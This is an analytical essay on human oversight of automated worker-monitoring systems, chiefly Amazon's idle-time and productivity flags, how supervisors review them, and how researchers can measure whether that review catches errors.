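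An average can also combine careful reviews with cursory ones. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a hiring manager who carefully weighs the successful candidate's profile but rejects others with a click because their automated scores are low. Platform reviewers might similarly investigate accusations against their busiest drivers and confirm the rest without investigating. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the reviews that ended in a penalty with those that did not.

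One also cannot tell from a log what overseers wanted to do. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, and client advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who thought a category was wrong but did not change it would have left the same record as one who never considered the question.

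### Planted errors

Planting errors comes closest to measuring the catch rate directly, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Many airports do this with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these inserted pictures on average.

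That figure may overstate the screeners' skill. When 51 of them rated a sample of 600 such images, they judged that 34% contained a visual artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some screeners may have been recognising the fakes, which would not help them find a real weapon.

Planted errors also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted examples matched the target. A company that keeps planting flags caused by dead batteries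 may therefore train its supervisors to spot dead batteries, and get a test score that overstates how well they catch anything else.

The ICO suggests testing human review through "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information. A platform could add invented drivers to a reviewer's queue. This is harder in a warehouse, because the supervisor would go looking for an invented worker, and a false flag on a real worker could lead to a real warning. Langer, Lazar and Baum also note that such tests need time and expertise, and that the results may not apply to other workplaces. Checklists take less time and expertise, but an organisation can meet every requirement for training and stop buttons even if its overseers never catch a mistake.

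### Reversals on appeal

An independent appeal gives someone else a chance to find what the first overseer missed, but appealed cases are not typical. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from Washington State in which platforms overturned 80% of deactivations on appeal. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* describes the figure more narrowly, as the share of drivers helped by the Drivers Union who got their accounts back, after a median wait of 111 days. Drivers who knew they had broken the rules may not have asked for help, and others with good cases may have given up or never heard of the service. The 80% is strong evidence that many wrong deactivations got past whatever review the platforms had, but it isn't the error rate for all deactivations.

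Health insurance in the United States shows how much uncertainty such a figure can leave, because the appeal rate there is also known. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the treatment requests denied by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for older people, and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 93 were at least partly overturned and 885 were never appealed. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

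Reversals don't always correct a mistake, either. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked a document. The prospect of outside review may also affect how often insurers reverse denials. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. Denials that the insurer upholds go automatically to an independent reviewer in Medicare Advantage but not in Medicaid managed care. Federal inspectors have suggested that this may encourage insurers to look more closely the first time.

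Auditing a random sample of decisions avoids depending on which workers appeal. Someone independent re-examines some of the flags that the overseer cleared and some that the overseer confirmed. In the warehouse illustration, a small sample of cleared flags is enough to tell the supervisors apart, since 90% of B's overrides were justified but only about 15% of A's. An auditor would need a large sample of confirmed flags, because about 11 in 100 are wrong for B and 15 in 100 for A. The EDPS cautions that sampling finds mistakes only after they have affected people, and does not help those whose cases are not selected.

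### What managers, workers and courts can tell

Managers can explain why they let a flag stand and describe corrections that never reach a log, such as fixing a worker's record before the system raises a flag. They are less reliable judges of how carefully they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks, distinguishes how carefully participants thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. An interviewer can ask about the first two but can't establish whether a supervisor actually finds and deals with defects.

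Interview findings also depend on which managers agree to talk. Those frustrated with the software may be more willing to take part, and may exaggerate either their helplessness or their defiance. If the company chooses the interviewees, the bias is probably in the opposite direction.

Workers know whether anyone asked for their side before imposing a penalty, and whether their answer made any difference. But they usually don't learn about flags that a supervisor cleared, so their accounts tend to understate successful oversight. Survey results also depend on who is recruited. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a survey by a civil rights organisation in which most deactivated drivers had received no prior notice and could not successfully appeal. That is compatible with the 80% success rate in Washington, where drivers had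 a union to represent them. A low number of complaints doesn't show that workers are satisfied, because they may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it.

Courts can compel a company to produce documents and make managers answer questions under oath, which makes their findings unusually strong evidence. But they only see the disputes that reach them, and companies sometimes concede those. In *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), a case before Australia's Fair Work Commission, Uber Eats chose not to contest that a deactivation was unfair. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber voluntarily restored a driver's account after the driver filed a claim, though the Commission still ordered reactivation. When a company concedes, a tribunal has less reason to examine how anyone reviewed the original decision, so the cases with full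 findings may be the ones the company thought it could win.

### Signs of real oversight

Drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. An outsider can seldom observe these directly, but they should leave traces in what overseers do. The most telling trace is that overrides fall mainly on wrong flags. Establishing that usually takes company data, so researchers often have to rely on other signs:

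- Overseers seek information that the system lacks, such as the worker's explanation or a fault report, before a penalty takes effect.
- They have enough time for inquiries, and spend more of it on unclear cases than on obvious ones.
- They can give reasons specific to the case, both when they override a flag and when they confirm it.
- They override more often when the system makes more mistakes, for instance during a scanner failure, and less often once someone has fixed the problem.
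- They sometimes decide in a worker's favour when this is inconvenient for the employer, and do not suffer for it.
- When the same mistake keeps recurring, they report it and someone changes the rule or threshold that causes it.

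## What do warehouse supervisors do when the system flags a worker?

Most of the detailed evidence about warehouse supervisors concerns Amazon. When its software records idle time, a supervisor usually asks the worker for an explanation before anyone imposes a penalty, and can excuse some or all of the minutes. Workers find the results hard to predict, because one supervisor may accept an explanation that another rejects. Supervisors seem to have much less discretion when the software flags someone for working too slowly.

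### From scans to idle minutes

Workers begin a shift by scanning their badge to log in to a workstation or handheld scanner, then scan almost everything they handle. Someone who puts goods into storage scans an item, then the shelf, then the next item. Software divides the number of items by the hours worked to get the worker's "rate", and times the interval between scans.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, draws on 135 interviews and Amazon's internal documents. Workers who stored goods in warehouses with robots reported targets of up to 350 items an hour, or about one every ten seconds. Amazon denies that it sets fixed quotas. The staff worked under Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the company, and workers with complaints were probably more willing to come forward, but the internal documents are harder to dismiss.

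Time off task comes from the same scans. According to the *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, which Amazon issued in 2019 to managers at its JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, New York, the tool ignored gaps shorter than five minutes and added up the rest. A worker with six five-minute gaps and ten four-minute gaps would therefore have accumulated 30 minutes of time off task.

Some warehouse jobs don't produce scans. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, quote a worker who trained colleagues and had to enter a code by hand because the computer otherwise showed no activity. Managers enter the codes for some other jobs, and if they forget, the system can flag someone who was working.

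Supervisors watch the figures on a laptop. One worker told the Senate committee's staff that the manager's screen showed a bar for each person, grey during normal work and blue for time off task. CNIL found a similar dashboard in France.

### The 2019 rules for supervisors

Amazon's lawyers filed the JFK8 guidelines with the National Labor Relations Board in February 2020 while defending the company against a charge that it had retaliated against a worker who collected signatures for a petition. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) made the documents public.

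On every shift, each area manager had to identify the "top offender", the worker with the most time off task, and hold what Amazon called a "seek to understand" conversation. The manager went through the gaps with the worker and subtracted any time lost to "true barriers", such as a mistake in the tracking. The remaining minutes determined the penalty:

| Time off task in one day | No such warning in the past 12 months | Already on a first written warning | Already on a final written warning |
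|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker could therefore lose the job over a single two-hour total, or over three half-hours on different days within a year.

Supervisors could not impose these penalties alone. They recorded the worker's answers on a form, and human resources had to approve every write-up. If the minutes pointed to a final warning or dismissal, someone from human resources joined the conversation and the worker wrote a statement. Afterwards, many workers could appeal to the site leader or to a panel of mostly hourly workers, but agency staff and people with less than 90 days' service could not.

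At JFK8, workers received warnings for idle time only after a supervisor had asked about it and human resources had agreed, which makes the process conditional in Wood's terms. The Baltimore letter describes a different process, in which warnings went ahead unless a manager stopped them.

The top-offender rule also limited whose idle time anyone examined. If one worker had 50 idle minutes and another had 45, the supervisor needed to speak only to the first, although both had passed the threshold for a warning. If the first had a good explanation, the supervisor could move on to the second, so accepting an excuse could mean another conversation on a busy shift.

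Amazon's filing included worked examples. In one, from March 2019, the tool had recorded five gaps for one worker. According to Vice, Amazon excused ten minutes in the toilet and five minutes of equipment trouble, which a process assistant had confirmed. It did not excuse 15 minutes when the worker had gone to the wrong floor, ten minutes of talking to a colleague, or 11 minutes that the worker could not remember. Those three gaps add up to 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. If the worker had remembered a good reason for the 11 minutes, the total would have been 25, which carried no penalty under the guidelines.

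In another case, the tool recorded three hours and 57 minutes against a worker. Amazon struck out the hour and 12 minutes (about 30%) that the worker could justify, including trouble with a workstation, but still dismissed them over the remaining two hours and 45 minutes.

Amazon submitted these cases in its own defence, so they are more likely to show the procedure working as intended than a supervisor rushing through it. The scale of discipline at JFK8 suggests that supervisors had reason to rush. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that Amazon issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices of all kinds there in the year to April 2020, when the warehouse had about 5,300 employees. An internal list obtained by Vice names 18 workers whom Amazon dismissed over eight weeks in early 2020 for more than two hours of time off task in a day.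 Neither figure includes the flags that supervisors cleared.

### What Amazon changed after 2019

In June 2021 Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's consumer business, announced in *Update on our vision to be Earth’s Best Employer* that the company would average time off task over a longer period. Conversations would then focus on cases where something had probably gone wrong in the operation. Clark did not give the new period's length or any new penalty thresholds. A year later, Amazon said the write-ups Reuters had obtained did not accurately reflect its current policies, according to *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse*, a Reuters report reprinted by Lincoln Daily News.

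By 2024 Amazon had two measures of idle time, which it defined in letters to the Senate HELP Committee. "Unknown idle time" builds up when a worker has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. "Time off task" now applies only to workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift.

This is officially much looser than the old rule, which counted every five-minute gap. But Amazon also disciplines workers for unknown idle time, and about half an hour of it could still lead to a warning. On 22 December 2023, the software recorded 48 minutes for a worker who said they had needed the toilet several times. The warehouse covers about a million square feet, and the supervisor exempted 14 minutes for the walk there and back. The worker received a written warning for the other 34. If the old 30-minute threshold still applied, exempting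 five more minutes would have prevented the warning.

A conversation with the worker can correct a mistaken record but leave a harsh rule in place. The supervisor in this case asked for an explanation, checked that the toilet had been open and changed the number. There is no sign in the warning that the supervisor thought the worker was lying. The supervisor had to decide how much time a person may reasonably spend in the toilet, and allowed only for the walk.

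### One explanation, different answers

Cheon and Erickson studied how workers experience this kind of management. Between September 2020 and June 2022, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, none of them managers, for an average of 81 minutes each. They worked at 16 sites in 12 US states and had been with Amazon for between six months and five years.

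The interviewees described supervisors with a good deal of discretion. A worker might have to account for as little as three to five minutes without a scan, which one interviewee called "bridging" dead time. Another, who had been asked about 20 idle minutes, said some managers believed the explanation and left the matter alone, while others blamed the worker and gave a verbal warning, which they could then escalate.

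Cheon and Erickson call such a manager a "context prober", someone who finds out whether an unusual figure has an innocent cause. They conclude that managers can strengthen or soften the software's effect. At least for idle time, this doesn't fit Briken and Taylor's description of managers who only execute decisions based on data.

Some interviewees thought that good relations with a manager helped keep their records accurate. The system once recorded an hour of one worker's time as a break the worker had not taken. The managers accepted that the worker had not taken it, and the worker felt lucky to have "a decent relationship" with them, because others might have got into trouble.

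That is probably favouritism sometimes, but a supervisor who knows a worker well may also be better at judging whether an explanation is true. A new worker, or one the supervisor dislikes, lacks this advantage and may also be telling the truth.

Supervisors have some reason to doubt workers' explanations. One interviewee described asking a friend at the next station to scan an item every few minutes so that the system wouldn't register a longer absence. Others knew which screen to leave open when they went to the toilet. A supervisor who has heard of these tricks may doubt honest explanations too. When a trick works, the system doesn't flag the worker, so nobody asks about it.

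Amazon describes the conversations mainly as a way to help workers. According to Clark, the company measures time off task primarily to find problems with tools and equipment, and only secondarily to identify under-performing workers. Amazon says managers follow up on long gaps to learn what "barriers" a worker faces so that someone can remove them. A worker interviewed by the Senate committee's staff described these questions as managers "hounding you".

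The 2019 guidelines support both accounts. Amazon told supervisors to speak to workers during the shift, before the workers had accumulated enough minutes for a penalty, and said the aim was not to write everyone up. But it also told supervisors to look for an "offender", and wanted workers to know that it was auditing their time. The standard text for a write-up leaves a space for the worker's explanation, then states that the behaviour violated company standards, whatever the explanation was.

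### Changing the record

Supervisors can also alter the data. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that managers edited individual employees' activity records to "hide hours" so that the managers' own throughput per hour would not look bad.

A team that processes 10,000 items in 100 hours has a rate of 100 items an hour. If the manager reassigns ten of those hours to an activity that the measure leaves out, the team's rate rises to 111 without anyone working faster.

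Editing can also benefit workers. Several told the Senate HELP Committee that when few orders came in, managers could recode their time so that the lack of work did not lower their rates.

In both cases a human has changed the system's record, and someone who saw only the edits might take them for overrides. But a manager who hides hours to improve a team's average has not checked whether the record was wrong, and may have made it less accurate. The claim that managers edit records to protect their own figures rests mainly on one worker's account, so such editing may occur, but we can't tell from this how common it is.

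### When the flag is a low rate

A supervisor can ask a worker what they were doing for 20 minutes, but a weekly average is harder to explain, particularly when the target depends on how fast everyone else worked.

Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak (2023), in *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation*, describe how this works in Poland. Both once worked at Amazon's warehouse in Poznań and know the system closely, but they also represent its workers in court against Amazon on behalf of a trade union.

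Each month, software reportedly sets the target for every task at a level that the slowest tenth of workers did not reach in the previous period. Each week, it averages a worker's results across tasks and compares them with the targets. Anyone below 100% receives a negative evaluation, with a printout about the need to improve. After the fourth negative evaluation in a short period, the system recommends dismissal. It can also recommend dismissing someone with six in a year after another poor week, even if they met the targets in between.

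Managers add very little to the score, according to Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak. A manager hands over the printout or the notice of dismissal, which a machine could do equally well. They argue that managers are only ratifying the score unless they have the authority to change a negative result and consider work that leaves no scans, such as helping a new colleague or fetching a ladder to reach a shelf safely.

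Polish courts have disagreed about the system. In 2018 and 2022 a court in Poznań upheld dismissals and found the evaluations objective and fair. In a third case, a lower court found in 2019 that the recommendation to dismiss depended entirely on the number of negative evaluations and was therefore fully automated. The appeal court agreed in 2020 and objected that some workers would always fail, however conscientiously they worked. The courts applied pre-GDPR law in all three cases.

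The 2019 finding is good evidence of how the recommendation arises, but not of how often managers declined to act on it. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak did not interview managers, and *The Algorithm's Middlemen* (2026), a study of middle managers at Amazon warehouses in the same country, describes subtle forms of resistance.

Each week, software in Amazon's American warehouses also ranks workers who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Amazon lowered the share to 3% in October 2020 and later raised it again. In Canada, leaked internal documents describe software that "automatically" identifies workers for termination, according to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*.

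Supervisors talk to slow workers too, but mostly to make them faster. Managers at several sites told the Senate committee's staff that they had to "audit" the lowest performers on every shift. One audit had them ask a worker to name their rate from the previous shift and the target for the day. Another had them time each step of the job and check whether the worker read the screen in less than a second. One manager felt uneasy about pushing someone who might be having a bad day, but said senior managers would blame poor results on missed audits. The committee could not establish how many warehouses use these audits.

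Supervisors do not always want less discipline than the software recommends. An internal Amazon analysis found that when the company paused automatic write-ups for speed in March 2020, warehouse managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety. The Senate HELP Committee took this as a sign of how much Amazon relied on discipline. The pandemic may have caused some of the increase, since it had just disrupted attendance and made safety rules more urgent.

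### Fewer penalties when workers are scarce

Whether a flag leads to a penalty can also depend on how badly the warehouse needs people. Michael Garrigan was an entry-level manager at Amazon warehouses in Phoenix from 2020 to early 2022. He told the news site Recode that the company was so worried about losing workers that it rolled back the policies managers had to enforce. Managers joked that it didn't matter what they wrote someone up for, because "we knew HR was gonna exempt it" (Mellor, *Amazon's warehouse problems*, 2022).

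Amazon had reason to worry about finding enough workers. According to a leaked internal memo from mid-2021, staff turnover was 159% in 2020, and the company would run out of people to hire around Phoenix in 2021. Amazon responded that the memo was a draft that didn't represent the actual situation, and that the company was hiring well in the area. Mellor does not report a reply to Garrigan's claim about exemptions.

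Other evidence makes the claim more plausible. A low-level manager elsewhere told the Senate committee's staff that when the site was short of people, management would not dismiss workers who had reached the write-up limit, provided human resources agreed. Amazon told the committee that it pauses non-automated warnings and write-ups during the peak holiday period. An internal chart shows write-ups for speed and quality falling from mid-August 2019 until the end of the year, then rising sharply in the first week of January.

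If Garrigan is right, human resources cancelled penalties because it needed the workers, whether or not the flags were correct. The cancellations helped workers whose scanners had failed as well as workers who had spent an hour in the break room, and neither group could count on the same treatment once recruitment became easier. Supervisors who expect someone above them to cancel every write-up have little reason to investigate flags carefully.

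### Who has to prove what

When idle time is disputed, Amazon already has a record of the minutes, and the worker has to explain them. Any gap the worker can't explain counts as idle, as happened with the 11 minutes that a worker at JFK8 couldn't remember. Even a supervisor who questions workers carefully can therefore penalise someone for having a poor memory.

Delay makes idle time harder for workers to explain. The 2019 guidelines required a conversation about it by the end of the worker's next shift, but the Senate HELP Committee found two cases in which more than ten days passed between the idle time and the meeting about its consequences. One worker told committee staff about timing everything on a watch, and another carried a notebook. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak report that supervisors in Poland often tell workers only the total for the day. Those workers may not know which minutes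 they need to explain.

Independent evidence can help either side. At JFK8, a process assistant confirmed the equipment trouble in one case, and video footage disproved a worker's account in another. But Amazon holds the footage and the fault reports, so a worker usually depends on a supervisor willing to look for them.

Workers seldom hear about the flags that supervisors clear, and they may not know whether a supervisor rejected an explanation after checking it, out of dislike for the worker, or on orders. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees each worked at a different site, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from individual supervisors and how much from local rules.

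Amazon could answer much of this question by comparing, for each supervisor, the idle minutes the system recorded, the minutes the supervisor excused and the penalties that followed. The spreadsheet it gave the Senate committee lists only disciplinary actions for idle time, so it leaves out workers whose explanations a supervisor accepted in full.

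## How free do warehouse managers feel to disagree with the system?

For *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, Miłosz Miszczyński, Aneta Pieczka and Jordan Klimek interviewed 26 middle managers from two Amazon warehouses in Poland. Almost all privately doubted the software's predictions. They mostly acted on their doubts where senior managers wouldn't notice, and two who had spoken up described trouble afterwards. Researchers have to ask supervisors, preferably away from work, whether they agreed with the penalties they let through, because Amazon's records could show how many idle minutes each supervisor excused but not whether they agreed.

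### Who talked to the researchers

The researchers held 14 interviews in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. Eight interviewees were operations managers, who run whole shifts or departments. The other 18 were more junior. They were area managers or entry-level staff in safety and human resources, so not all of them dealt with flags.

The researchers found interviewees through personal networks, and acknowledge that this may have brought them too many frustrated managers. To compensate, they looked for people who didn't fit the pattern and compared what they heard with company documents and dashboards. They had not set out to study resistance to technology and didn't tell interviewees the full purpose of the study, so managers were less likely to give the answers the researchers wanted. But the researchers couldn't use a dashboard to confirm that a manager had quietly let a worker off, and people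 tend to remember their own conduct favorably.

Most of the managers quoted about softening workers' scores were operations managers, so the study has less evidence about area managers, who held most of the conversations about idle time under Amazon's rules at JFK8. It also omits the interview dates to protect the interviewees, so readers can't tell whether managers became bolder or more cautious between 2018 and 2025.

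### Open and hidden disagreement

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* takes its main idea from James C. Scott, who studied how people without power resist those who have it. Scott distinguished what such people say in front of the powerful from what they say and do among themselves. He used the term "infrapolitics" for concealed, everyday resistance, such as gossiping or working slowly on purpose.

Managers can disagree with the system openly, by telling those above them, or in secret. Suppose a workstation breaks down and the worker's score drops. A manager who disagrees openly tells human resources or a senior manager that the score is wrong, and asks them to cancel it or fix the cause. One who disagrees in secret accepts the worker's explanation, takes the matter no further, and lets everyone above believe that the procedure ran as usual.

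Managers may spare the worker whether they disagree with the system openly or secretly, so even hidden disagreement can genuinely challenge a single decision. But only open disagreement reaches someone who could repair the workstation or change how the software treats breakdowns.

### Forecasts that managers don't believe

Amazon's software predicts how much work is coming, and managers are supposed to plan accordingly. One operations manager described three or four systems for predicting deliveries and unloading that didn't "see" each other, and thought a crystal ball would do as well. The manager said everyone in the warehouse knew that Germans ordered more when it rained for weeks in the summer, so it was time to call the employment agencies and prepare overtime. The manager was amazed that a whole data team in Seattle had missed this.

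Another operations manager estimated the error rate at 40 or 50% and saw no point in "wasting energy" on proving the predictions wrong. The team adjusted its staffing through extra leave or overtime without telling higher managers. If the results then differed from the plan, a "good, cohesive narrative" could explain the difference. At least two interviewees used their own spreadsheets or calculations to account for things the software left out.

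These managers clearly trusted their own judgement and acted on it. But they were correcting forecasts, not flags against workers, and a manager who corrects a forecast is mainly helping Amazon get its orders out, as the researchers acknowledge. For a worker, the correction may simply mean an extra shift.

Some of the other workarounds did not correct anything. One manager said there were too many metrics, some of them contradictory, and that the aim was to make sure everything "shows green" on the boards. Another said people were afraid to discuss the "pink" metrics. Managers who choose which metrics to meet are protecting themselves from criticism, and the metrics may become less accurate as a result.

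### Giving workers a way out

Managers came closer to overseeing the software when they talked to workers about low scores. One operations manager tried to avoid quoting numbers in these conversations, though the manager's own example included one. The manager would ask why Robert's productivity was 20% lower than that of others on the same line, whether something had broken down, and if so, why he hadn't reported it. The manager meant these questions to put workers at ease, even those suspected of slacking.

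A second operations manager went further and said that managers could "discredit those standards and reports" when a technical problem explained the result. If someone's computer had broken, managers could listen and offer "a way out".

How much this helped workers depends on whether their scores changed. In the Polish system that Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak describe, the software recommends dismissal after a fourth negative evaluation in a short period. A manager who gets a bad week removed from the record makes that recommendation less likely. If the manager only refrains from scolding the worker, the week still counts towards the four. The managers' accounts don't make clear which they did, and none of the managers quoted describes stopping a dismissal.

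Some managers tried to prevent low scores. When assigning jobs, one team considered that an older worker might load containers well but struggle to read the small print on a scanner. The manager called this an internal rule of the team. It probably spared some workers repeated flags that would have been accurate but unfair.

At annual or semi-annual evaluations, managers also used Amazon's Leadership Principles, the official code that one interviewee said everyone knew by heart. They defended a worker against a negative assessment, or argued for a promotion, by saying the worker had demonstrated one of the principles. Using the company's own language let them disagree in front of colleagues without appearing disloyal.

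All of these methods work better against faulty measurements than against harsh targets. A broken computer is an acceptable excuse because accepting it doesn't mean changing the target. Asking Robert the question means assuming that he should be as fast as the people beside him. Other workers are slow because of age, or fall short of a target that a tenth of the workforce will always miss. They need a manager willing to say that the target is wrong.

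Leniency also takes time. One operations manager said that "the extra amount of work and explaining" made it impossible to keep up in the long run. Accepting the score requires no explanation, so a busy week gives managers a reason to accept it.

### The price of speaking up

The manager who talked of discrediting reports also described losing the backing of human resources after standing up for workers "a bit too often". Nobody then warned the manager that someone was "setting a trap". The manager doesn't explain what the trap was, and human resources might tell the story differently. The researchers see the episode as a reason why managers prefer to disagree in secret. The Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers wouldn't have applied.

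Another manager asked two or three questions during the question session at the end of a meeting and was reprimanded the next day for supposedly showing the site in a bad light. This manager was also one of the two interviewees who kept private calculations. It isn't clear whether the calculations or the reprimand came first, but a manager who can't question the plan in a meeting has good reason to check it privately.

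A third manager had learned to stay quiet when the senior team was silent, because an awkward question would only bring stress and enemies. A fourth, after disagreeing with a superior, did as told in "a kind of Italian strike", a Polish expression for obeying so slowly or literally that the work suffers. Redundancies also made managers more cautious. One area manager was the only person left from the team of about ten they had joined.

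Managers who disagreed couldn't always just stay silent, because the job also required enthusiasm. They led meetings of about five minutes at the start of the shift and after lunch, where they praised results and announced the next targets. One manager wondered, "who am I doing this for?", while the workers waited for the meeting to end. Another disliked giving out "Bezosy", tokens named after Amazon's founder that workers could exchange for gadgets, but worried about not seeming "engaging" enough. These rituals make it harder for senior managers to tell who actually agrees with them.

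This kind of pretence may also be common outside warehouses. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* reports on interviews with 50 middle managers and attributes the pretence partly to the shortage of other jobs.

Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek attribute much of the silence to local conditions in Poland, where unions are weak, there is little bargaining across the industry, and managers have few formal ways to challenge a metric. The manager who received the reprimand said that on calls with other European sites, French and British colleagues would say plainly that something couldn't be done and how much time they needed, but "we're forbidden from doing that". The British comparison complicates the explanation, because *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025), a policy report on warehouses in Belgium,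 Poland and Britain, describes British labour relations as also weakly regulated, with limited collective bargaining.

The Polish sites' place in Amazon's network may matter more. These sites often serve the German market and offer cheaper labour. Zanoni and colleagues report that an hour of work cost an average of €17.30 in Poland in 2024 and €29.20 in Britain. Managers of a site that wins business by being cheap and reliable may feel they can't admit a problem. This is a guess based on one manager's comparison, but it would explain why people at the same company, with similar software, feel so differently about contradicting it.

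### Does quiet correction protect a faulty system?

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that hidden discretion helps individuals but also makes the system more durable. If a forecast is much too low, for example, a manager who distrusts it might bring in extra people so that the orders leave on time. Central management then sees that the site met its targets, concludes that the system works well, and has no reason to fix the forecast.

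The researchers similarly argue that managers provide a "moral alibi" for harsh rules when they bend them or soften bad news about performance. The system then seems more flexible and humane than it is, and workers may tolerate what they would otherwise resist.

Managers say in the interviews that they hide their corrections. But the researchers didn't interview anyone at headquarters, so the argument's claim about what central management concludes from a site's results is an inference.

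Forecasts are also a weak example, because Amazon can find the errors by comparing predicted orders with actual ones, whether or not a manager complains. The workaround may still hide how much trouble an error caused. But when a worker gets a low score, perhaps only the worker and the manager know that the workstation was down for 20 minutes. If the manager excuses the score and says nothing, no one else finds out, and the next worker at the same station gets a low score too.

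The "moral alibi" works only if workers notice that managers are being kind, and there is some evidence that they didn't. Miszczyński interviewed 85 workers at Amazon's warehouse near Poznań in 2017 for *Technological Transparency in the Workplace* (Miszczyński and Klimek, 2023). One said of the managers, "The system decides, they just follow the procedure". If many workers felt that way, managers weren't lending the software much legitimacy. However, those interviews came before all of the interviews with managers, and workers often don't know what a manager has spared them.

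A more favourable reading is that quiet correction is how managers oversee the system when objecting openly is dangerous. Excusing the worker with the broken computer helps that worker even if headquarters never hears about it. A manager who protests, loses the support of human resources and leaves can't help the next worker, and their replacement may not excuse anyone.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect of reporting a fault depends on the response. Suppose a faulty workstation gives 20 workers a month a wrongly low score, and a manager quietly excuses 12 of them, or 60%. After a year, 96 wrong scores still stand. If the manager also reports the fault and someone repairs it after two months, only 16 stand. If the manager is instead reprimanded for the report and becomes too afraid to excuse anyone, all 240 stand.

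| What the manager does | Result | Wrong scores that stand after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses 12 workers a month and says nothing | The fault continues | 96 |
| Excuses them and reports the fault | Repair after two months | 16 |
| Reports the fault | Reprimand, and the manager stops excusing workers | 240 |

On these figures, speaking up does more good on average only if the chance of a repair is above about 64%. A manager who has seen a colleague reprimanded for asking questions could reasonably estimate a lower chance, even without considering the risk to their own job. The manager can only guess at this chance, which the company can change by treating reports differently.

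Both readings can be true of the same person. Staying quiet may be the best a manager can safely do for workers, even if the workstation stays broken. The favourable reading covers only part of what the Polish managers described, though. Excusing a score after learning about a breakdown is oversight, but arranging the metrics to show green is not, even if it feels rebellious.

Hidden disagreement might still lead to change. Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek suggest that if managers on several shifts share the same workaround, or agree among themselves that a metric is unrealistic, the company may eventually revise the metric or write the exception into its procedures. They describe no case in which this happened. Until the company makes an exception official, it depends on which manager is on shift, and a worker who changes teams may lose it.

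### Do managers merely execute the data?

Earlier research portrayed managers as having less room for judgement. *Fulfilling the 'British way'* (Briken and Taylor, 2018), the source of the description of management as executing decisions based on data, drew on the testimony of workers at Amazon's warehouse in Swansea, most of them agency temps. Such workers see the manager who brings bad news, but are unlikely to see a private spreadsheet or an evaluation meeting where somebody defended them.

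Delfanti interviewed managers as well as workers for *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism*, and describes a more active role for managers. In this account, Amazon managers exercise "a form of despotism" that digital tools strengthen. This differs somewhat from carrying out what the data recommend, because such managers have plenty of discretion and may use it to be harsher than the software. Some American managers may have done so when Amazon paused automatic write-ups for speed.

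The managers in the Polish interviews do not fully fit either description. They had considerable power over their workers and could decide, for example, whether to believe Robert. But they had very little influence on the people above them, who set the targets, so they had no say in whether Robert's target made sense.

*Amazon Is the New FIAT* (Delfanti, 2018) suggests how Amazon may come to have managers who keep their doubts to themselves. At the company's warehouse near Piacenza, Italy, a worker skilled with the software that allocates tasks might see newer colleagues promoted because they were more obedient and professed more faith in the company. If promotion often works like that, some of the people best able to spot the software's mistakes never become supervisors, and those who are promoted have already learned that agreement is rewarded.

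None of this requires especially powerful software. *Burocrazie algoritmiche*, which draws on interviews, observation and first-hand work experience in two Amazon distribution centres, treats algorithms as one part of a wider system of rules and practices, much like an older bureaucracy, and argues against the "myth" that algorithms organise work there. The Polish managers' stories support this view, since people issued the reprimand and withdrew the support. Amazon could therefore give its managers more freedom to disagree without changing the software.

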